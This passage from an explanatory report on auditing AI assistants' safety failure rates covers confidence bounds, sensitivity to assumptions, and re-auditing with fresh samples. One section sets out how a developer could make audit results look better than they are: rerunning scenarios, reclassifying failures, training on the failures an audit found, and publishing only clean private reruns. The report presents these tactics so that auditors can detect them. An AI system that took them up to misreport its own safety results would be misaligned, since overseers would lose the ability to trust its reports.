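| Agents using tools | 900 | Campaign | Six campaigns | No rate per request | Campaigns with the same instructions and length | None |

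The agent row can include a note that the upper bound on another campaign's chance of success is 39%. That number should not appear in the column of failure rates, because readers would compare it with 0.58%.

Neither of the categories in the first two rows had a failure. The medication bound is lower than the self-harm bound because the auditor collected more evidence about medication, so the rows do not show that medication answers are ten times safer. The medication evidence also concerns questions that no user sent, and it is weak for narrow groups within the category. The 20 transcripts on child overdoses come from only two scenarios, and the same calculation gives them an upper bound of about 32%.

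A reader should be able to see how far the bounds depend on assumptions.

| Assumption | Medication | Self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the finished table | 0.58% | 6.1% |
| The grader's 80% comes from a test on 50 known failures | 0.86% | 9.0% |
| All ten transcripts from a scenario always share one outcome | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| The bounds for all three categories hold together with 95% confidence | 0.79% | 8.2% |

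Each row after the first changes one assumption. The medication bound is fragile because it rises fivefold if the transcripts within each scenario always have the same outcome. The self-harm bound is high but depends on fewer assumptions.

### Questions to ask about a table

A reader who has only the table and its appendix can still find most of the serious problems by asking:

- Do the numbers of tests and failures use the same unit?
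- How many separate scenarios, users or campaigns produced the transcripts, and how many came from the largest source?
- Did every request in the stated population have some chance of selection?
- Where did the intra-cluster correlation come from, and what is the bound if it is 1?
- How many known failures did the auditor show to the grader, and how many did it catch?
- Did the developer use these scenarios, or failures on them, to improve the system?
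- When did the auditor fix the categories and the sample size, and how many other audits took place?

Margins of error provide another check. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.45% (± 0.46%) of harmful requests in its standard mode and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. The overall rate was 98.76% (± 0.29%). If these are ordinary 95% margins, they correspond to about 2,800 independent tests in each mode and 5,600 overall. The overall margin therefore matches the result of treating the two modes as independent. If the same requests went to both modes, the results were probably correlated. If the errors in the two rates had a correlation of 0.5, the overall margin would be 0.36 points and the effective sample size about 3,700.

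### How a developer could inflate the count

The easiest way to make a category's evidence look stronger is to run the same scenarios more often. With 100 transcripts per scenario instead of ten, the medication category would have 12,000 transcripts, and treating them as independent would give a bound of 0.025%. The beta-binomial model reduces this overstatement, but the bound-equivalent sample size would still rise from 517 to about 1,300. That increase depends on the model's assumption about how failure rates vary between scenarios. If a few scenarios fail 20% of the time and the rest never do, ten runs per scenario are worth about 430 transcripts in total, and 100 runs are worth about 480. An audit that finds no failures cannot show which pattern is right, so readers should be suspicious of a large gain from extra runs.

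Moving a failure to another category is harder to detect. Suppose one of the 60 self-harm transcripts had failed. The upper bound on the self-harm failure rate would be 7.7% before any correction for grading. If the developer argued that the user was really asking about an overdose and moved the transcript to medication, that bound would drop to 5.0%.

Another method is to fix the failures that an audit found and run the same scenarios again. The earlier version of the assistant failed 11 of the 120 medication scenarios. If the developer trained the new version on those 11, a clean second run shows that the training worked on them. It provides much less evidence about similar scenarios that nobody wrote, and the figure of 517 would no longer describe the evidence. Kaur recommends that independent organisations keep test sets to which developers have only controlled access.

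A developer can also repeat the audit privately with fresh transcripts and publish only a clean result, meaning one with no failures. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing no failures in 299 transcripts. After 14 private attempts, the chance of at least one clean result is about 50%. Registering each audit before it begins would expose the unpublished attempts.

Stating a favourable mix of requests can have a similar effect. In deVadoss's simulation, shifting the stated mix towards easy requests raised the share of wrong passes to 45.7%. deVadoss proposes that a regulator compare the stated mix with real traffic and impose a penalty that grows with the squared difference. With a penalty weight ten times the value of passing, wrong passes fell to 0.2%, the same as with the honest mix. A developer can still gain from a small exaggeration, because the benefit is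 larger than the penalty. The scheme also needs someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider, to observe the traffic.

### Re-audit with a fresh random sample

A fresh sample can expose most of these tactics, because the developer has had no chance to prepare for it. The new auditor should first decide which claim to test. For medication, new scenarios written to the same instructions would test the bound in the table. Real requests would show whether the bound also holds in ordinary use.

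Suppose the new auditor draws 500 real medication questions, one per user, and experts grade every answer. If the true failure rate were 0.58%, the sample would contain about three failures on average, and would contain seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven failures would therefore be good evidence that the bound does not hold for real questions. If the experts found no failures, and missed none, those 500 transcripts alone would give an upper bound of 0.60%. That is close to the bound from 1,200 written tests, and it applies to the questions users send.

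For self-harm, another 60 clean transcripts from the same version and population would cut the bound from 6.1% to about 3.1%, provided the new auditor set the number in advance.

Testing the effective sample size requires a system that sometimes fails. The earlier version of the assistant failed 2% of the medication tests, with an effective sample size of about 420. If 420 is right, two audits of that version with separate sets of scenarios should give rates within 1.9 percentage points of each other about 95% of the time. If the 1,200 transcripts were independent, the rates should be within 1.1 points just as often. If several repeat audits often differed by more than 1.1 points, that would show that the nominal count overstated the evidence.

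The re-audit can also test the auditors. deVadoss suggests using a sealed audit of real traffic to score the first auditor on how close their stated failure rate was to the rate the sealed audit finds. On average, an auditor scores best by stating the true failure rate in deployment. This works only if someone independent of the developer grades the new sample, because whoever decides what counts as a failure can still produce a low failure rate.
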